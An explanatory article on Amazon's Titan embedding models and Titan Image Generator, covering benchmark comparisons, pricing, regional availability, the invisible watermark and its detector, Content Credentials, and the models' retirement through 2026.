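Titan came last in the test. It cost the same as Ada and 125 times as much as bge-base, which performed best and produced embeddings half the size. The open models' cost is an estimate that assumes a rented server kept busy. A company with only occasional searches would also pay for the server's idle time and for someone to maintain it. The sums are small, though. Embedding a million passages of 500 tokens would cost $50 with Titan and 40 cents with bge-base.

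Schmid also found the service awkward to use. It processed about six documents per second, so a million would take 46 hours. Amazon had not published a list of supported languages or a tool for counting tokens. When Bedrock rejected a document of 18,422 tokens, Schmid had to keep shortening it until it fit. AWS contacted Schmid after the post appeared, and by November 29, 2023 it had added batch processing and a list of languages.

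The test did not include grouping documents by topic, one of the uses Amazon advertised, and it gave little indication of how well Titan handled languages other than English. Eight datasets chosen by one person can also favor some models over others. Titan's input limit was 16 times that of the open models, an advantage that would barely show in a test made up mostly of short texts. But AWS's own advice to split documents makes that advantage less important for search.

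Hugging Face had an interest in open models doing well, but Schmid published the code so that others could repeat the test, and a gap of more than eight points is hard to explain by the choice of datasets alone. In late 2023, a company that could run its own server had good reason to choose an open model for short passages.

### Tests of V2

AWS reported an average of 60.37 for V2 on MTEB. This can't be compared with the original model's 66.01, which Schmid measured on only eight datasets. AWS also published results by language. Hugging Face's *Bedrock Titan Text Embeddings v2* lists the model's accuracy at identifying reviews that describe things that didn't happen as 79% in English, 80% in Japanese and 71% in German.

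*ChemTEB* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2024) compared 34 embedding models, including both of Titan's text models, on chemistry texts. The tasks included searching, sorting Wikipedia articles by subject, and recognizing when two texts describe the same substance. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large came first overall and an open model, Nomic Embedding v1.5, came second, ahead of both Titan models. This fits Schmid's finding that there were good paid and free alternatives. The models generally did very badly at matching names to SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters. The researchers attributed this to training, since none of the general-purpose models had learned the notation.

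By August 2026, a broad comparison of embedding models could leave out Amazon's. Sanchez and Dehnad tested 13 models from eight other makers, although they used Bedrock to access Cohere's. They also found that NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2, a free model and the standard one in the research they examined, has a license that forbids commercial use. The best alternative with a commercial license trailed it by 2.31 percentage points at finding the needed passages until July 2026, when NVIDIA released a commercially licensed model that matched it.

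### Titan and Nova embeddings in late 2026

AWS's *Titan Text Embeddings V2* listed V2 as active in 21 Regions in November 2026, up from two at the model's release. AWS's *Amazon*, a catalogue of the company's own models, listed the original text model and the multimodal model as active in April 2026. The catalogue also wrongly listed Titan Text Large as active almost six months after that model's end-of-life date. But AWS's November list of past and scheduled retirements included no Titan embedding model, so the original text model and the multimodal model are probably still available.

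The catalogue also has an active entry called "Titan Embeddings G1 - Text v2", which is easy to confuse with V2 but has a different identifier. In November, AWS's *Titan Embeddings G1* still listed a description as coming "soon".

By March 2026, AWS's *Overview of Amazon Titan models* no longer listed Titan's text generators, but it still listed V2 and the multimodal model. The embedding models have probably lasted longer partly because retiring one would force customers to process their whole collections again. People also still choose them for new work. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026), a study of how to test image search, used Titan Multimodal Embeddings on the recommendation of a company working with the researchers.

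Amazon's newer model, Nova Multimodal Embeddings, became available on October 28, 2025. It represents text, documents, images, video and audio in one embedding space, so a typed question can find a moment in a recorded presentation. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens of text, far more than Titan's multimodal model, and splits longer video and audio into segments of up to 30 seconds. AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* lists available embedding sizes of 256, 384, 1,024 and 3,072 numbers. At the largest size, embeddings for a million passages take up 12.3 GB, twice as much as with the original Titan model.

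AWS has not set an end-of-life date for Nova Multimodal Embeddings, and eWeek did not name it among the Nova models Amazon was scaling back in July 2026.

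## Titan Image Generator and its invisible watermark

AWS previewed Titan Image Generator, a model that made and edited pictures for businesses, on the day it released Titan Multimodal Embeddings. The model put an invisible watermark in every picture so that software could later identify the picture as Titan's. AWS opened the model to all customers in April 2024 and released a second version that August. Amazon has since retired Titan Image Generator and the image generator that followed it, and it is unclear whether the watermark detector still works.

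### Making and editing pictures

AWS announced the preview of Titan Image Generator on November 29, 2023, at re:Invent, its annual conference. Customers could describe a new picture in English or upload an existing one and ask for changes. Swami Sivasubramanian's example on stage was replacing a picture's background with a rainforest, according to PetaPixel's *Amazon Launches its Own AI Image Generator* (2023). The model could also extend a picture past its edges or redraw part of it. Customers chose the part to redraw by supplying a mask, a black-and-white image with that area in black, or by naming an object and letting the model find its outline.

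When AWS made Titan Image Generator generally available on April 23, 2024, it began letting users supply up to five reference pictures. In AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, Antje Barth asked for a "parrot eating a banana" and then repeated the request with a cartoon parrot and a sketch of a bird as references. The second result combined the styles of the two reference pictures.

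Amazon released the second version in August 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Amazon Releases Second Version of its AI Image Generator With More Controls* (2024). Customers could now supply a picture whose outlines the generated image would follow, set a color palette, or remove a background in one step. They could also fine-tune the model on a particular shoe, handbag or pet and then generate images of that subject in new scenes. In an example from AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator v2 is now available in Amazon Bedrock*, a model trained on a photo captioned "Ron the dog" could draw Ron in a superhero cape.

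AWS gives the price of fine-tuning as a formula in AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, its user guide:

Total price = steps × batch size × price per image seen

The batch size is the number of pictures the model processes before each adjustment, or step. The smallest automatic job, with 500 steps of eight pictures at $0.005 per picture, would cost $20. A job of 8,000 steps, the top of the usual range, would cost $320 with the same batch size. A fine-tuned model could no longer redraw parts of a picture, extend it or follow a color palette, so a retailer that wanted both pictures of its own handbag and those tools needed two models.

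Titan Image Generator was a diffusion model. It turned the prompt into an embedding, found nearby embeddings that corresponded to images, and used them to turn random values into a rough picture, which it then expanded to full size. It had no built-in knowledge of anatomy or of how light behaves, so hands and faces could come out wrong. Text longer than a few words was usually illegible. AWS's service card, *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), shows a living room that the model designed, with distorted chair and table legs and too many lights. When AWS asked it to leave out the extra lights, the model did so but also changed some of the furniture.

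Customers complained that the first version sometimes blocked harmless prompts, and AWS's figures support this. The acceptance rate for a set of common nouns and short phrases rose from 76.7% in the first version to 91.5% in the second. For 100,000 ordinary photo captions, it rose from 86.5% to 91.6%.

### Training images and copyright

Amazon declined to say exactly where the training images came from, or whether it had permission from all the creators or was paying them, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot excerpted. Artists had already sued other makers of image generators for using their work without permission. AWS names only broad types of sources in the later service card, as it did for Titan Text Premier.

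Sivasubramanian promised that Amazon would protect customers accused of infringing copyright with Titan's images. AWS's uncapped indemnity for Titan's text models also applied to the image generator, and its standard terms covered claims about the training data. This was a sensible way to divide the risk, since Amazon knew what was in the training data and its customers did not, but it offered nothing to artists whose work Amazon might have used.

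AWS also designed the model to avoid imitating existing works. For example, it was supposed to refuse a request for a pit bull terrier dressed as Fred Flintstone.

### A mark in the pixels

An image file stores metadata, such as the date and camera type, separately from its pixels. A company can label a picture as AI-made in the metadata, but the label disappears if someone takes a screenshot or a website saves a copy without the metadata.

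An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. In a simple scheme, software makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, in a pattern people can't see. A detector that has the pattern checks whether the pixels match it more closely than they would by chance. Titan could produce pictures of up to 1,408 by 1,408 pixels, or nearly two million in all. A pattern spread across that many pixels can survive some cropping and compression, though heavy editing may weaken it too much to detect.

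Amazon has not said whether Titan's watermark worked this way. It wasn't clear what kind of mark Amazon was using when Gizmodo published *Amazon’s New AI Image Generator Creates an ‘Invisible Watermark’ on Every Deepfake*, and a spokesperson later commented only on detection. The service card doesn't explain the method. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details could help people remove the mark, but it also makes Amazon's claims harder to check.

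Vasi Philomin, the AWS vice president for generative AI, told The Verge that the watermark would not affect how a picture looked or slow the model down, and that it "cannot be cropped or compressed out". ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* (2023), which repeats the interview, adds that Philomin linked the watermark to voluntary commitments Amazon had made at the White House in July 2023. In its July 2024 report, *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI*, AWS pointed to the watermark and a new tool for detecting it.

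### Checking a picture

During the image generator's preview, only AWS could check for the watermark. On April 23, 2024, AWS opened the detector to customers in the console, the website where they manage Bedrock (AWS, 2024). It also previewed DetectGeneratedContent, an API that let a company's own software run the same check.

In the console, a user uploads a JPG or PNG file of up to 18 megabytes and selects "Analyze", and the page shows whether the detector found a watermark. Software using DetectGeneratedContent sends the picture and the Titan model's identifier, and receives the result "GENERATED" or "NOT_GENERATED". A positive result comes with a confidence level, which may be low if someone has modified the picture.

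Barth demonstrated the interface with two pictures. It returned "GENERATED" with high confidence for the green iguana she had made with Titan for the preview, and "NOT_GENERATED" for a meerkat facing the sunset, which she had made on Bedrock with Stable Diffusion XL. Barth correctly concluded that Titan had most likely not made the meerkat, but someone who saw only the result could easily take the AI-generated picture for a photograph.

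A negative result therefore has at least three possible explanations: the picture is a real photograph, it came from another generator, or it is a Titan picture that someone altered too much for the detector to recognize.

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures, 400 of them AI-made, including 20 from Titan. A perfect detector for Titan's watermark would find those 20. Of the remaining 980 pictures, 380 (39%) would still be AI-made, barely less than the original 40%.

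A positive result means more, but how much more depends on how often the detector flags pictures that Titan didn't make. If 20 of 1,000 pictures came from Titan, and the detector found all 20 but also flagged 1% of the other 980, it would produce about ten false positives. About a third of its positive results would then be wrong.

AWS hasn't published how often the detector misses Titan images or flags real photographs. In the user guide, AWS calls detection "highly accurate" without giving a number. The service card does include many percentages on other subjects. For example, 99% of the housekeepers in one test were female when the prompt didn't specify gender.

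Even a correct positive result doesn't mean that everything in a picture is AI-generated. If a retailer photographed a real handbag and used Titan to add a rainforest background, the finished picture would presumably carry the watermark.

### The "tamper-resistant" claim

AWS wrote that the watermarks were "designed to be tamper-resistant", which is more cautious than Philomin's claim. It also warned in the user guide that detection may be less accurate for modified pictures. Philomin could still be right, because a watermark might survive cropping and compression but not other changes. But AWS published no tests showing how much someone could crop or compress a picture before the detector failed.

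In 2024 the AI security company HiddenLayer found that it could add Titan's watermark to real photographs and remove it from generated images. At the time, even a high-confidence detection result did not prove that Titan had made an image. AWS changed the system on September 13, 2024, and HiddenLayer reported that the flaws were fixed.

The repair dealt with the flaws that HiddenLayer reported, but it doesn't show how well the watermark would resist other attacks. AWS's service card, which describes the generator as of December 2024, after the repair, gives no results for tampering. "Tamper-resistant" fairly describes AWS's goal, but there is too little evidence to say how far AWS achieved it.

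### Content Credentials

When Amazon previewed the model, VentureBeat pointed out that the company was not using Content Credentials, a shared standard for recording how a file was made. If every company has its own watermark, someone with a picture of unknown origin has to try one detector after another. On September 12, 2024, Amazon joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes the standard (C2PA, 2024). Eight days later, Amazon added the credentials to new pictures from both versions of the model (AWS, *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator*, 2024).

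The Content Credentials in Titan's pictures are signed metadata that record the model, the platform and the type of task. The signature lets software detect later changes to the record. Anyone can read the credentials without an AWS account by dragging the file onto a public website called Verify. The type of task could be useful for the handbag photograph, because it should show whether the picture was edited or made by Titan from a text prompt alone.

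But people can strip the credentials from a file, as they can any other metadata. AWS acknowledges that Verify can't identify a Titan picture once someone has removed them. The watermark and the credentials therefore have different weaknesses:

| | Invisible watermark | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the pixels | In the file's metadata |
| What it reveals | That Amazon's model made or edited the picture | The model, platform and type of task |
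| How to read it | AWS's detector | Verify or another tool that supports the standard |
| After a screenshot | May survive, but AWS gives no figures | Lost |
| If it is missing | The picture may still be AI-made | The picture may still be AI-made |

### Retirement

Amazon launched its next image generator, Nova Canvas, on December 3, 2024, four months after Titan's second version. It also had built-in watermarking, according to AWS's *Nova Canvas*, and AWS extended the detector to cover it.

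AWS's May 2026 schedule listed the second version of Titan Image Generator as Legacy from December 30, 2025, with an end-of-life date of June 30, 2026. *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a post written with the help of a language model on the personal software blog Barking Iguana, reports that the model ended on that date. AWS's November records are consistent with this. They no longer listed the model as awaiting retirement, and their list of retired models went back only to July, too late to include a June retirement. The same list shows that Nova Canvas ended on September 30.

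Titan's images remain in circulation, so people may still need the detector. On August 29, 2026, two months after AWS retired Titan, its user guide still explained how to use the detector in two Regions. By then AWS described both the console tool and the software interface as a preview, although it had announced the console tool's general availability in 2024. The latest versions of AWS's programming toolkit did not include the interface, so developers had to install a separate one.

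Barking Iguana, written after Nova Canvas had also ended, says that AWS documents no way to run the detector. That conflicts with the August guide. The blog may be wrong, or AWS may have removed the instructions after August. The detector only has to look for the watermark, so AWS could keep it running without the generator. But in Barth's demonstration the request had to name the Titan model, and Bedrock now rejects requests for new images from that model. AWS's retirement rules don't mention detection requests. The detector was probably still working in late August, but its status in December is uncertain.

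This matters most for pictures that Titan made before September 20, 2024, which have the watermark but no Content Credentials. If AWS has closed the detector, the public cannot identify them from the files alone. People can still identify later pictures through Verify if the metadata is intact.

Barking Iguana recommends that companies keep their own record of each picture as they make it, including the model, the prompt and a hash (a short code calculated from the file). This record doesn't depend on Amazon keeping a detector available. But even a slight crop changes the hash, so a company would need another way to match an altered copy to its record.
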